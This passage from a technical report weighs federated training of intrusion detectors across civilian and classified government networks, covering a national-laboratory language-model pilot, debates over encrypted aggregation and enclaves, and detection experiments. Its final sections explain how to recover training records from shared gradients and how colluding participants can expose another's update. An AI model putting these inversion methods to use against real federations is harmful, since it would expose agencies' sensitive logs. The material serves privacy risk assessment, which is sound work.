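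The advocates' case is strongest if it includes the masks or multiparty keys that they leave out. They could then promise the classified network's operators that no other agency, including the one running the server, would see the network's individual update as long as the proofs' conditions hold. They could add that training alone is risky too, because a model trained on one network may miss an attack that another agency has already seen and labelled.

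### A pilot at three nuclear weapons laboratories

Filmore calls for pilots, shared standards and real-world testing. The closest public example is a language model that the Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories built together. *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (Sandia Lab News, December 2025) describes the project. Sandia led the work, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, funded it.

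The laboratories face much the same problem as the separate networks. Commercial language models often answer the laboratories' specialised questions badly because the relevant data isn't public, and each laboratory holds data that it can't easily share with the other two. The pilot is part of a larger Sandia National Laboratories project, *ASC Federated Models*, to build models for "ND" (presumably nuclear deterrence) applications. The goal is to shorten modernisation work that now takes more than a decade.

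The team named the model Chandler, after a city in Arizona that is a symbolic midpoint between the laboratories. The team used NVFlare, an open-source program from NVIDIA, to exchange and average the weights after each round.

Programme executives at the three laboratories agreed a memorandum of understanding on managing data and transferring weights. According to Sandia Lab News, the agreement made the sharing possible. It is a useful precedent for transferring weights between institutions whose data is hard to share.

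Carlson's slides, *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (2026), describe how the team continued training Meta's Llama models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights, on two collections of text. The first contained about two billion tokens, or word fragments, from scientific papers posted online since January 2024. Because these papers are public, the team could also train on all of them in one place for comparison. The second was real data from the laboratories. Sandia's initial share was about 150 million tokens, and the three shares were uneven.

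For the timing tests, the team split the public papers three ways:

| Model | All papers in one place | Sandia's share only | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| 8 billion weights | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| 70 billion weights | 38 hours | 12 hours | Still in progress |

The largest model trained faster than the middle one because it ran on 64 processors instead of four. In the federated runs, three machines divided the work over eight rounds. If each machine's share took about as long as Sandia's, roughly 4 of the 11 hours and 13 of the 28 were not spent training. The machines had to exchange weights and wait for one another, and Carlson notes that the times can include queuing for a supercomputer.

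These figures are better evidence about the software than about cooperation between institutions, because at least two of the three machines, Hops and El Dorado, belong to Sandia. Carlson also gives no scores comparing the federated models with those trained in one place, so the timings don't show whether the federated models were as good.

Memory was a serious problem early on because an aggregator has to hold several copies of the model. Carlson puts one copy of the largest model at about 130 gigabytes, so keeping three laboratories' versions and their average in memory at once would take about 520 gigabytes. The laboratories ran NVFlare on login nodes, the entry machines of a supercomputer, which have limited memory and many other users. NVFlare's developers reduced memory use by transferring weights in their original format and streaming them through files. They also cut network traffic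 by sending the weights at lower precision. Carlson says memory is no longer a bottleneck.

A shared detector should avoid this problem altogether. The largest Llama model has nearly 400,000 times as many weights as Emanuello and Golczynski's detector.

Synchronisation is a more serious objection. The server and the laboratories must stay in constant contact, even though they are idle for most of a complex training run, and Carlson identifies this as a source of failures. The slides recommend looser synchronisation and saving progress so that training can restart from that point. Separate security domains would need both, because messages between them may well arrive late.

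The pilot is weaker evidence that updates are protected. The laboratories connect to the server through SSH tunnels, which encrypt traffic in transit. The accounts describe sharing weights and do not mention encrypted aggregation, so the server presumably sees each laboratory's weights. A diagram in Carlson's slides seems to place that server at Sandia, which is also a participant. The team considered swarm learning, in which a randomly chosen participant does the averaging. It used federated averaging for the larger models because swarm learning needed too much memory on the participants' machines.

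Sandia News' *AI and Computing* presents the prototype as proof that laboratories can share a model while protecting their data. The prototype shows that the records can stay where they are, but not whether someone could recover parts of them from the weights or the finished model. According to Sandia Lab News, further research aims to ensure that the model "will not memorize or replicate the shared data," but the publication reports no test of this. Oak Ridge and Argonne, two other Energy Department laboratories, are working on privacy and traceability controls for federated training, according to ORNL.

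Chandler is a language model, so the pilot doesn't show that shared training improves detection. NNSA's director of advanced computing wants to train and retrain models on classified datasets, but it isn't clear from the accounts whether the prototype used any. The three laboratories work for the same agency, which made it easier to agree on terms. A civilian agency and the operators of a classified military network would have to agree without a shared programme office.

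### A doubt in the NSA's own journal

Emanuello and Golczynski favour federated training within one organisation. Its main purpose there is to save bandwidth. Secrecy matters less, because anything an update reveals about a log goes to an organisation that already owns the log.

When organisations train a model together, federated training has to keep each one's data secret. Early supporters promised that it would, but Emanuello and Golczynski call such privacy claims "grossly overblown". They warn that updates can reveal properties of the training data, or even whole records, to casual attackers. More thorough extraction may take substantial resources, but they argue that information about computer networks is valuable enough to justify them. By that reasoning, protection that suits phone users' typing habits could be far too weak for a classified network's logs.

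They conclude that, without advances in "techniques such as homomorphic encryption", the technology can't sufficiently reduce the risks of training across organisations. Current protocols are fast enough that speed is no longer a strong objection to such encryption. An advocate could also point out that they don't discuss masking, which Bonawitz and colleagues had published seven years earlier. Their criticism may therefore apply mainly to federated training without encrypted aggregation.

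Even so, encryption answers only part of Emanuello and Golczynski's criticism. They cite *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, a 2023 paper by Boenisch and colleagues about a dishonest aggregator, which many of the security proofs exclude. The proofs also set no limit on what the sum itself reveals. The overhead of hiding individual updates now seems low enough to meet the condition, but the broader doubt about leakage remains open.

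The article also gives the judgement of two researchers in 2024, and The Next Wave (2024), the journal that published it, states that its authors' views are not necessarily those of the NSA. Neither researcher is known to have commented on the question since.

The closest thing to a later official position is *AI Data Security*, guidance that the NSA (2025) released with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its intended readers include civilian agencies and owners of national security systems. The version published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists federated training among privacy-protecting techniques. It recommends combining training with secure multi-party computation, the family of methods that includes encrypted aggregation, and warns that the computation required may limit its use.

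This advice is more favorable to federated training than the 2024 article and more specific about the cryptography than the advocates are. But it covers AI data in general and doesn't endorse training a model across classification levels.

Emanuello and Golczynski want much the same outcome as the advocates, but they disagree about whether the privacy protection is good enough to begin training together. They end by hoping that better privacy methods will let organisations do so, because attackers currently benefit from the lack of collaboration among defenders.

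### Aggregation in attested hardware

An attested enclave is a hardware-isolated environment that proves to outsiders which program it is running. The domains could agree on an aggregation program, check that the enclave is running it, and send it their encrypted updates. The program would decrypt the updates, add them up, and release only the total. If the enclave works as intended, the agency that owns the server cannot read the updates or change the calculation.

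FedTech recommends such hardware, under the name of trusted execution environments, to protect the model and data during training. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre likewise advises organisations to use secure enclaves to keep sensitive information protected and unaltered during computation. Neither explains how a federation of security domains would use one.

The program inside the enclave can read each update, so it can compare the updates before adding them. If the classified network's change is 31 when it is normally close to 1, the program can reject it or flag it for explanation. An aggregator that receives only masked or encrypted numbers can't make that comparison without extra cryptography. The enclave can also sign its result, which would expose a server that computes 12 and announces 20. The participants don't have to exchange masks or decrypt the sum together,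 so fewer messages pass through a guard.

In return, they have to trust the chip and its manufacturer. If someone finds a way to look inside the enclave, they can read every update in it, whereas with a multiparty key, someone who breaks into the server gets only encrypted numbers. This matters most when one domain's server is in another domain's building, where staff have physical access to it. A federation could use both methods, and FedTech and the joint guidance recommend combining encryption with isolated hardware. The case for hardware is therefore mostly a case for adding it to encryption, though an enclave that inspects updates must be able to read them.

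### An authority at each boundary

Encryption and enclaves control who can read an update, but Withanage and colleagues ask who has the legal authority to release it. Their example is a German police agency with case material that must not contribute to a model that other jurisdictions receive. If there is only one shared model, the agency can comply by leaving the material out of training, but then its own detectives and neighbouring forces, who may lawfully use the material, also lose the benefit.

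They propose an additional aggregator at the legal border, which can use a restricted update in a model that stays inside the border and leave it out of the model that goes outside. In government, this would let several classified networks train a detector for their own use, while an authorized body decided what could contribute to a version shared with civilian agencies.

The argument for putting this power at the boundary is about responsibility, because an aggregator there can belong to a body with authority over the data and can keep a record of decisions in one place. A participant may have the authority to withhold its own data, but it can't easily show others that it did so, or limit how far an update's influence spreads once the update is part of a shared model. A central server can record every decision, but its operator may have no authority over the data.

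Withanage and colleagues accept that agencies could instead run two federations, one inside the boundary and one across it. They object that this doubles the work and that the inner model learns nothing from the outer one. They reject fully decentralised designs because these have no point where anyone can apply a restriction. Swarm learning, which the nuclear laboratories considered, would probably have the same problem, because the averaging moves between places at random.

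Their view also conflicts with encrypted aggregation, which hides individual updates and so makes it harder to establish afterwards who contributed what. Hospitals can usually accept this, because outsiders have little reason to contest where an update came from, but police work may be challenged in court. Government networks could also need to trace updates. If a shared detector started to miss an intruder's activity, investigators would want to know which domain's updates had caused this.

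Encryption does not hide participation either. Withanage and colleagues point out that a long absence from training can suggest that an agency is running a sensitive operation. A boundary aggregator that combines several networks' updates could conceal one network's absence from outsiders, but the absence would still be visible to the aggregator.

The only evidence for the design is a simulation on one computer, with honest agencies, correct labels and no encryption. It shows that software can apply such a rule, but it can't show that officials would label updates correctly or agree to release any.

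### Where the views part

The first dispute is about how much training together improves detection. The advocates expect varied data to produce a better model, and Emanuello and Golczynski expect the same within one organisation. Neither has shown that logs from a civilian agency improve a detector on a classified network, or that classified logs improve a civilian detector. The gain depends on how much the attacks on the two networks have in common and how far their normal activity differs. If the gain is small, even a slight risk of leakage may outweigh it.

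Everyone who considers leakage closely accepts that an unprotected update can reveal something about its training data, but they disagree about how much protection is enough. Supporters of encrypted aggregation have to show that the sum of three or four updates, and the model trained from them, reveal little about any one domain. Using an enclave doesn't remove the need to show this, because an enclave also releases a result. A boundary authority can prevent leakage from an update by withholding it, but the outer model then learns less.

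The views also differ in how the domains must trust the aggregator. With encrypted aggregation, they don't have to trust it with individual updates, but they may still rely on it to follow the protocol. With an enclave, they trust the hardware and the agreed program. Withanage and colleagues would have agencies trust a body with legal authority over them. Such a body exists within one jurisdiction but may not exist between domains. Keeping training inside one organisation, as Emanuello and Golczynski prefer, mostly avoids the need for this trust.

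The views divide differently over poisoning, where secrecy can help the attacker. Filmore counts resistance to compromised participants among the strengths of federated training, while researchers at Virginia Tech consider such participants an unsolved security problem for military federations and plan several layers of protection against them. Enclaves and boundary aggregators can inspect updates that encrypted aggregation hides. How much inspection helps depends on whether poisoned updates look different from legitimate ones, which is doubtful when the domains' data already differs so much.

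The last dispute is over what may lawfully be released, and better cryptography may not resolve it. FedTech and Filmore suggest that agencies can meet their obligations by keeping raw data on their own systems. But joint guidance published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre says that the output of an AI system should generally have the same classification as its input. If officials apply that rule to updates or to the finished detector, a model trained partly on classified logs would be classified, and a civilian agency could not receive it without a formal release decision.

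## How much detection improves when networks train together

The alternatives to a shared detector are one that each network trains alone and one trained on everyone's logs in one place. In published experiments, training together improves detection a great deal over training alone when another participant has labelled an attack that is missing from a network's own logs. It helps much less, and sometimes makes detection worse, on traffic and attacks already in those logs. Pooling the logs usually works better than federated training.

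Encrypted aggregation should hardly change these results, because it produces the same average apart from small rounding errors. Noise added to protect privacy would lower accuracy further.

### An anomaly detector on an unfamiliar computer

Emanuello and Golczynski trained their autoencoder on three of the five Windows computers in their data, which came from DARPA's OpTC dataset. Each of the three supplied 24 million records from the three days before a red team, a group that attacks a network to test it, began work. They then tested the detector on all five computers during the three days of the attack. The red team attacked two of the computers used in training and one that was not.

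On the two attacked computers from the training group, much of the malicious activity scored clearly higher than ordinary activity. The detector missed one small stage, of only about 100 malicious events, in the attack. Scores on the two computers that the red team left alone stayed close to the expected level, even though one of them was not part of the training.

The detector did worse on the attacked computer whose data was not used in training. Malicious and benign scores overlapped more, and both precision and recall (the share of malicious records found) fell significantly. The hourly counts of high scores still rose during the heaviest early activity. Emanuello and Golczynski think the main reason is that the training data included too little activity resembling normal work on that computer. A domain that receives a shared detector without helping to train it could have the same problem.

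The researchers compared the federated model with models they had trained on single computers in earlier work. The earlier model did better on the unfamiliar computer, but its training also emphasized rare terms, a method that was too slow once the servers had to exchange gradients. Federation may therefore explain only part of the difference.

Emanuello and Golczynski did not train a detector on pooled records, but their method comes close to it. The servers exchanged gradients after every batch, and averaging the gradients of equal batches gives nearly the same step as one large pooled batch. The experiment therefore can't show what federated averaging would lose by training locally for much longer between exchanges.

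### Malware that only another network has labelled

*CELEST* provides the best evidence for the advocates' claim that one network can learn about attacks from another. In it, Ongun, Boboila and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on records of web requests from two university networks. Their 2025 journal version reports the same main results.

The researchers mixed real ordinary traffic with web requests from malware run in isolated test environments. Mirai and Gafgyt, which hijack internet-connected devices, were each treated as one group of malware, and seven families that steal data made up a third. In each test, each university had labelled examples from only one group, and its detector had to find malware from the other university's group.

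The scores here are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across different alarm thresholds and has a maximum of 1. At the first university, a local detector trained on Mirai scored 0.26 on the data-stealing malware, while the shared detector scored 0.75. The gain was much smaller on Gafgyt, where a local detector trained on Mirai scored 0.88 and the shared detector scored 0.93. Mirai and Gafgyt behave alike, so the local detector already recognised most of the Gafgyt traffic. Similarly, a classified network would gain most from training with a civilian agency whose attackers use methods that the classified network has not yet seen but will later face.

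At a threshold that caught 90% of the malicious requests, the shared detector wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 1% of benign ones. The busiest half-hours contained 31,000 requests after the researchers filtered out popular sites, so a rate of 1% would produce about 310 false alarms in each. Ranking requests by score gave analysts a more manageable list. On one test day, at least 90 of the top 100 requests at one university and 86 at the other were malicious. These requests included 42 malicious web addresses that a commercial detection system had missed.

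Ongun and colleagues also released a modified version of Mirai on their own machines at both universities in June, August and October 2021. Only the first university labelled the attack, and all the training data came from June. The shared detector achieved these scores at the second university:

| Days of training | June attack | August attack | October attack, with changing server names |
|---|---|---|---|
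| 3 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The second university's own classifier scored zero because it had no labelled examples of the attack. This comparison probably overstates the gain, since a real operations centre would also have an anomaly detector, signatures and reports from other agencies.

Federated training also can't transfer knowledge that no participant has. When neither university had labelled any of the three malware groups, the shared detector scored between 0.06 and 0.22. Scores rose to between 0.69 and 0.87 when analysts could label up to 500 suspicious requests. That limit appears to apply to each half-hour training round, and labelling that many requests so often would be far too much work for most operations centres.

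Ongun and colleagues trained only one component on pooled logs, the one that turns web addresses into numbers. It scored 0.88, the same as the federated version.

### What the participants lose by not pooling logs

*Federated Cyber Defense* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua and colleagues, 2025) tested ransomware detectors on records of how programs read and wrote data on four Windows 7 machines. Detectors trained on one machine classified between 90.5% and 93.0% of the test examples correctly. The federated detector, trained with the platform of the researchers' own company, Sherpa.ai, reached 98.6%, and the detector trained on pooled records reached 99.9%.

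The federated detector improved on the best local detector by 6% and on the worst by 9%, which the company advertises as the improvement over local training. The test examples came from all four machines, so about three quarters of them were from machines that any given local detector had not been trained on. The result therefore shows that the shared detector works on more machines, but not that it protects any one machine better than that machine's own detector would. The model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, so the result is also weak evidence about averaging neural network weights.

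Compared with training on pooled data, federated training can lose accuracy mainly through more false alarms. *A Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Scheme based on Federated Learning* (2021) used two public datasets to represent two organisations. On the first, the federated detector found 94.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4.7% of benign traffic, while the pooled detector found 99.4% and wrongly flagged 0.7%. On the second, the two detectors did about equally well. The experiment has no useful local-only comparison, because its "localised" detector was trained on one organisation's data and tested on the other's.

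The largest test, reported in *Cerberus* (Naseri, Shen and colleagues, 2022), used about 35 million security events that one company's product had recorded at 5,419 organisations during a week in 2021. The model predicts which of 1,465 types of event will happen next on a machine, not whether current activity is malicious. Its precision was 0.84 with pooled training and 0.69 with federated training.

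About 80% of the organisations still did better with the shared model than with their own on a test that covered every type of event. The organisations whose data contributed most tended to gain least. Among the 20 most influential, about 11 benefited, and a few would have done better with their own model. A government network that has faced many kinds of attack may likewise gain little by joining.

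Training together might also help when each network sees only a fragment of a larger campaign. *Federated Attack Campaign Detection via Contrastive Encoding of Threat Indicators* (Röder, Babu and Schleif, 2026) tests this by dividing traffic from 13 botnet campaigns, in which attackers control groups of infected computers, among ten simulated participants. Each participant saw parts of three to five campaigns. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the classes, was 0.48 for local training, 0.49 for ordinary federated averaging and 0.50 for the paper's own method. The paper does not test pooled training.

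These scores are poor as well as close together. Only 2.2% of the traffic came from botnets, so if the detectors only separated benign from malicious traffic, one that never raised an alarm would also have scored about 0.49. Röder and colleagues had chosen training settings that suited their main aim of comparing participants' updates to identify those facing the same campaign. Their method did this well on the botnet data, but ordinary federated averaging did about as well. Comparing updates also requires the aggregator to see each one separately, which encrypted aggregation prevents.

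### Why different networks are hard to average

The survey *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) notes that participants' networks can differ in traffic volume, devices, services and types of attack. A single alarm threshold may therefore not suit every domain. Suppose that 0.1% of benign events score above 5 on the civilian network and 1% do on the classified network. A shared threshold of 5 would give the classified network ten times as many false alarms per benign event.

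Emanuello and Golczynski avoided this problem by setting each computer's threshold from its own benign records. Separate domains could do the same without sharing anything.

Long periods of local training also make the participants' models diverge. Suppose a model has a single weight, $w$, and the civilian agency's error is $(w-2)^2$ while the classified network's is $9(w-6)^2$. The total error is lowest at $w = 5.6$, where it is 14.4. If each domain trains until its own error stops falling, they send back weights of 2 and 6. The simple average is 4, where the total error is 40. Another round doesn't help, because the two domains return to 2 and 6.

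If the networks exchanged updates after every small step, the average would move towards 5.6. But each exchange has to cross a security boundary, so a federation may have to accept a worse model to reduce crossings. The problem is less severe when the networks are similar, because real models have many weights and can sometimes fit both networks.

To test larger differences between participants' data, Naseri and colleagues rearranged the data so that each participant had only one type of event. Precision fell from 0.69 to 0.53.

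### Fine-tuning and partly shared models

The usual remedies let each participant keep a model that suits its own network. In *Hierarchical Personalized Federated Learning for Fine-Grained Intrusion Detection*, Azad and Atkison (2026) compared several of these remedies on CICIDS2017, a public dataset of network traffic. They split the data among six simulated participants at two sites and gave most examples of each attack type to one participant.

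FedProx, one of the remedies, penalises a participant's model for moving far from the shared one during local training. FedRep shares most of the neural network but lets each participant keep its own final layer. Azad and Atkison's method first trains a model across all six participants, then adapts it to each site, and finally lets each participant fine-tune it on local data.

The table shows F1 averaged over eight classes, one benign and seven malicious, so that rare attacks count as much as common ones. "Own traffic" means each participant's detector was tested on traffic like its training data. "All traffic" means it was tested on a sample from the whole dataset.

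| Training | Own traffic | All traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Local only | 0.829 | 0.591 |
| Plain federated averaging | 0.718 | 0.687 |
| FedProx | 0.562 | 0.579 |
| FedRep | 0.789 | 0.581 |
| Federated, then fine-tuned | 0.832 | 0.639 |
| Pooled | 0.796 | 0.684 |

Plain averaging made the detectors worse on their own traffic. Fine-tuning recovered the loss but was not clearly better than local training, because the difference of 0.003 was smaller than the variation between runs. On all traffic, plain averaging did about as well as pooling, and fine-tuning lost part of that benefit.

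Azad and Atkison also tested each detector only on the other participants' traffic, where the fine-tuned models scored 0.578 and the local ones 0.528. A domain that fine-tunes a shared detector can therefore expect to do about as well as before on familiar traffic and somewhat better on attacks so far seen only elsewhere. It could instead run the shared detector alongside its own, but analysts would then have two sets of false alarms to check.

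One important advantage of fine-tuning for separate security domains is that it happens inside each domain and sends nothing more across the boundary. The choice of method still needs care. FedProx scored far below plain averaging in this test, and with the traffic grouped into four broader classes, FedRep scored 0.640 on participants' own traffic, compared with 0.948 for local training.

### Weak tests of a hard problem

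Many of these experiments split one dataset and treat the pieces as separate organisations. Azad and Atkison's six participants had very different attacks, but their benign traffic all came from the same network. Röder and colleagues' ten participants all used traffic captured at one university. A civilian agency and a classified network are likely to differ at least as much in their normal activity as in the attacks they face, and normal activity is what triggers false alarms. These splits therefore probably make shared detectors look better than they would be in practice.

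Ongun and colleagues also couldn't separate the benefit of more data from the benefit of more varied networks when they tested larger federations. They created up to 30 participants by dividing the two university networks into smaller parts. Detection of the data-stealing malware at the first university improved from 0.71 with four participants to 0.81 with 30, but the larger federations also had more training data.

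The public datasets have other weaknesses. Azad and Atkison removed about 331,000 duplicate records from CICIDS2017, nearly 12% of the total. If duplicates remain, the same record can appear in both the training and test data, and the detector can score well by memorizing it. One of the two datasets in the 2021 experiment is 99.6% attack traffic. The researchers used equal numbers of benign and malicious examples from each dataset, so their accuracy figures can't show how many alerts would be real on an ordinary network.

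Labels can be doubtful even in a carefully staged attack. Emanuello and Golczynski note that some OpTC records may be labeled malicious only because they are linked to a program the red team used. A detector that does not flag such a record scores lower, even though leaving it unflagged may be reasonable.

High accuracy can also hide serious failures. Azad and Atkison report an average accuracy of 99.75% for their fine-tuned detectors in the eight-class test, but the detectors missed 44% of botnet traffic and labelled 0.58% of benign records as attacks. On a network with a million benign events a day, that would mean 5,800 false alarms daily. The rarest class had only 14 test examples, so its score could easily change by chance.

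Attacks also change after training. In CELEST's October exercise, the attackers' servers had new addresses and names, and the shared detector's score fell to 0.67 from a perfect result in August. *Incremental Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in IoT Networks* (2026) proposes updating the shared model periodically to handle such changes. Separate security domains would then have to keep releasing updates indefinitely.

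None of these studies uses real data from both civilian and military networks. DARPA created OpTC on a test network, CELEST covers two universities, and Naseri and colleagues used events from customers of a security company. The studies can show that a detector sometimes benefits from other organisations' data, but it is unknown how much a civilian agency and a classified network would gain from training together.

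### Sharing indicators and detection rules instead

Agencies can already tell one another about attacks without training a model together, by sharing rules that describe suspicious behaviour or indicators of compromise, such as the addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that attackers use. An indicator works as soon as another agency loads it, and a reviewer can read it before release, which isn't possible with a detector's weights.

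Ongun and colleagues argue that indicators quickly become useless because attackers change their servers and methods. Röder and colleagues make the same point and add that organisations are often reluctant to share indicators. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither group compared its detector with a network that received the other participants' indicators.

In the June CELEST exercise, the attackers' server changed its address every 30 minutes, but infected machines found it through a single domain name. If the first university had shared that name, the second could probably have found the infected machines without a trained model. In October, the domain name changed every 30 hours, so a shared list would soon have been out of date. The shared detector's gain over shared indicators was therefore probably much larger in October, even though its score was lower.

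A good behavioural rule might also have detected the October attack, despite the changed names. The researchers had added a program that contacted the attackers' server every 700 to 900 seconds through network port 2323, and a rule could have looked for this pattern if the October attack kept it. Analysts would first have had to notice the pattern, while a model might learn it from labelled examples.

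The two approaches can also support each other. Ongun and colleagues labeled malicious traffic for training using domain names and addresses from a commercial detection system, so their shared detector depended partly on indicators. Röder and colleagues built indicators into local training, but this did not clearly improve detection.

A fair test would compare the shared detector with each network's local detector at the same number of alerts per day, after giving the local detector the indicators and rules that the other domains are allowed to release.

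## What updates reveal when only a few domains take part

Encrypted aggregation hides each domain's update but not the sum of the updates, and every participant receives the resulting model. With three government networks, the sum can reveal a lot about one of them, even if every participant follows the protocol and studies only what it legitimately receives. Whole log records are hard to recover from the sum after long local training. It is probably much easier to learn which names appear in another network's logs, or to test whether those logs contained a particular record.

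### Subtracting what you already know

In a federation of two domains, encrypted aggregation can hide the updates from an outside aggregator but not from the other participant. Each participant knows its own update and can work out the sum of both by comparing the shared model before and after a round. If the civilian agency and the unclassified military network contribute changes of 4 and 7, the sum is 11, and the civilian agency can subtract its own 4 to get the other network's 7.

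When the classified network joins with its change of 1, the sum is 12. The civilian agency now knows that the two military networks' changes add up to 8, but not whether they are 7 and 1 or 5 and 3. Two participants that share their updates with each other can still calculate the third's update exactly, for every weight in the model.

The same team may defend both military networks. If it can see both of their updates, it can subtract 7 and 1 from the total of 12 to get the civilian agency's update, 4, without breaking any rule of the protocol. The civilian agency should probably count the two military networks as one participant when it judges its own risk. The classified network's update is better protected, because exposing it would take cooperation between the civilian agency and the unclassified military network, or an intruder in both.

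Weighting the average by record counts gives the third domain little extra protection. With shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the average change is 4.6. The civilian agency and the unclassified military network subtract their contributions of 2.4 and 2.1, which leaves 0.1. If they know that the classified network holds a tenth of the records, they multiply by ten and get its change of 1. If they don't, they still know its whole update except for a single scaling factor, and some attacks need only the ratios between the values in the update.

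If the classified network misses a round and the other two domains continue, each of those two learns the other's update exactly. To prevent this, a federation of three would have to cancel such rounds, giving up the protocol's tolerance for dropouts. An aggregator that violated the protocol could also expose a participant's update by averaging the same set of updates with and without it. *DIST-FL* (2026) gives the formula.

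*Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) argues that encrypted aggregation is critical for consortia of institutions because it prevents anyone from tracing a leak to a particular participant. Even if participants don't collude, as the paper assumes, this claim is doubtful for three domains that know one another. If the civilian agency finds an unfamiliar user name in the sum, it must have come from one of the other two networks, and the name's format may well show which one.

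### A ceiling on what the sum reveals

Elkordy and colleagues put an upper limit on how much the sum can reveal about one participant's update. For a single round, Elkordy and colleagues prove that the mutual information is at most

$$\frac{d^*}{2}\ln\frac{N}{N-1} \;+\; \frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)\,B}$$

Here $N$ is the number of participants, $B$ is the number of records in each participant's batch, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the gradients. The effective dimension $d^*$ is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary, and is at most the number of weights.

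The first term treats the other participants' updates as noise. If all the updates vary equally and follow a normal distribution, the sum has $N$ times the variance of a single update, and the other participants' updates together have $N-1$ times that variance. The standard formula for a signal in noise then gives half the logarithm of $N/(N-1)$. The second term corrects for gradients that are not quite normal, and it shrinks as batches grow.

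The first term comes to the following for each effective dimension. A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.

| Participants | Nats | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.026 | 0.037 |

If Emanuello and Golczynski's detector had 10,000 effective dimensions, the first term would allow about 2,900 bits to leak per round with three participants. Each of their 27-field log records takes at most about 360 bits, given a vocabulary of 10,667 terms, so this ceiling is high enough for eight complete records. With 20 participants, it is high enough for one. The guarantee is therefore weak for three participants, although the ceiling doesn't show that anyone could extract this much.

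The bound also rises with every round, so after eight rounds it is eight times as high. $N$ excludes colluders, dropouts and any participant that studies the sum, since that participant can subtract its own update first. When the civilian agency in a federation of three studies the other two networks, $N$ is therefore 2. If two of the three collude, $N$ falls to 1 and the bound becomes infinite, which is correct because the two can subtract their own updates from the sum and recover the third exactly.

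Unequal weights shift the risk towards the largest participant. With shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and updates that otherwise vary equally, the same reasoning gives about 0.76 nats per dimension for the largest network, 0.11 for the middle one and 0.01 for the smallest. The aggregate would reveal little about a classified network with few records if its data resembled that of the other networks.

The main problem with the bound is that it assumes every participant's data comes from the same distribution. Elkordy and colleagues chose this assumption because a bound for differing distributions would depend on the details of each one. The proof also covers only participants that send the gradient of a single batch, not federated averaging. It excludes some common parts of neural networks, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

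Other participants' updates hide a domain's update only in the positions where they vary too. Elkordy and colleagues give an example in which three participants' updates are zero in the same positions and a fourth's are not, so anyone who sees the sum can read the fourth participant's values there. The researchers consider this unlikely in practice, because participants with similar data tend to change the same weights. But it seems quite likely for a classified network with its own programs, addresses and user names.

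Elkordy and colleagues also estimated the leakage in experiments with small image classifiers. With more than 20 participants, the sum of the participants' updates from one round revealed less than 5% of the information in a participant's batch of photographs, and less than 2% for a batch of handwritten digits. A batch contained 32 images, so 5% is as much information as 1.6 images contain.

With federated averaging, the figure fell below 0.1%, but it was now measured against a participant's whole dataset of 1,000 or more images, and the absolute amount was similar. When the researchers gave participants different mixes of images, leakage also fell as the number of participants grew. That is mildly reassuring, but in the test with photographs, all the images came from the same ten classes, and separate domains can differ much more than that.

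### Recovering a record from its gradient

Gradient inversion, the reconstruction of training records from an update, is easiest to follow for one record and a model's first layer. Let $x_j$ be the record's values, such as a port number or a packet size. Each unit $i$ of a linear layer multiplies them by weights and adds a number called a bias:

$$z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j + b_i$$

Training computes how the error $\ell$ would change with each weight and each bias. By the chain rule,

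$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i}\,x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i}$$

Dividing the first gradient by the second leaves $x_j$, the original value, as long as the bias gradient isn't zero.

If a connection used port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, and the bias gradient is 0.02, the weight gradient for the port is 0.02 × 443, or 8.86. An observer can divide 8.86 by 0.02 to get 443. The same division works for every other field. If the participant sends the weight changes from a single training step instead of gradients, both numbers are also multiplied by the learning rate, which cancels in the division. Models often scale port numbers to a small range, but an observer who knows the scaling can reverse it.

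*FedDef* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) examines this attack for network intrusion detection and shows that it fails when a batch contains more than one record. With a second record, for port 22, and an error signal of 0.01, the total weight gradient is 8.86 + 0.22 = 9.08 and the total bias gradient is 0.03. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives about 303, which matches neither port.

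The result is still informative. It is two thirds of 443 plus one third of 22, and another unit in the same layer mixes the same two records in different proportions. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, prove that these proportions always add up to one. With enough units, an attacker can find the space that must contain every record in the batch and search only there, as their attack on images does.

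Some methods recover a whole batch exactly. Bouros and Liavas describe one called SPEAR, which relies on ReLU. A unit whose output is zero for a record contributes no gradient for that record, which helps to separate the records mixed together in the update. In the simplest case, a unit is active for only one record in the batch, and dividing its weight gradient by its bias gradient returns that record. Another method, DAGER, attacks language models. Because text consists of tokens from a known list, an attacker can test whether each token fits the gradient.

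Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, made that approach less sensitive to rounding and noise. On batches of 16 text sequences, their attack scored about 60% on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the reconstruction shares with the original. They tested it on one participant's gradient rather than a sum across participants. Like text, logs consist largely of terms from a limited list, so this kind of attack seems more relevant to them than attacks on photographs.

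Where exact methods don't apply, attackers can search for records that reproduce the gradient they observed. They start with random records, compute the gradient the current model would produce from them, and repeatedly adjust the records to bring that gradient closer to the observed one. If the process goes well, the adjusted records end up close to the real ones.

*TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) adapted this to tables, which are much closer to logs than images are. A field such as the protocol has a few possible values with nothing in between, so a guess is hard to adjust gradually. The attack therefore represents each guess as probabilities, such as 70% one value and 30% another, and picks the most likely value at the end. It also runs from many starting points and takes the median. Fields on which the runs agree are usually correct, so an attacker can tell which parts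 of a reconstruction to trust without seeing the original.

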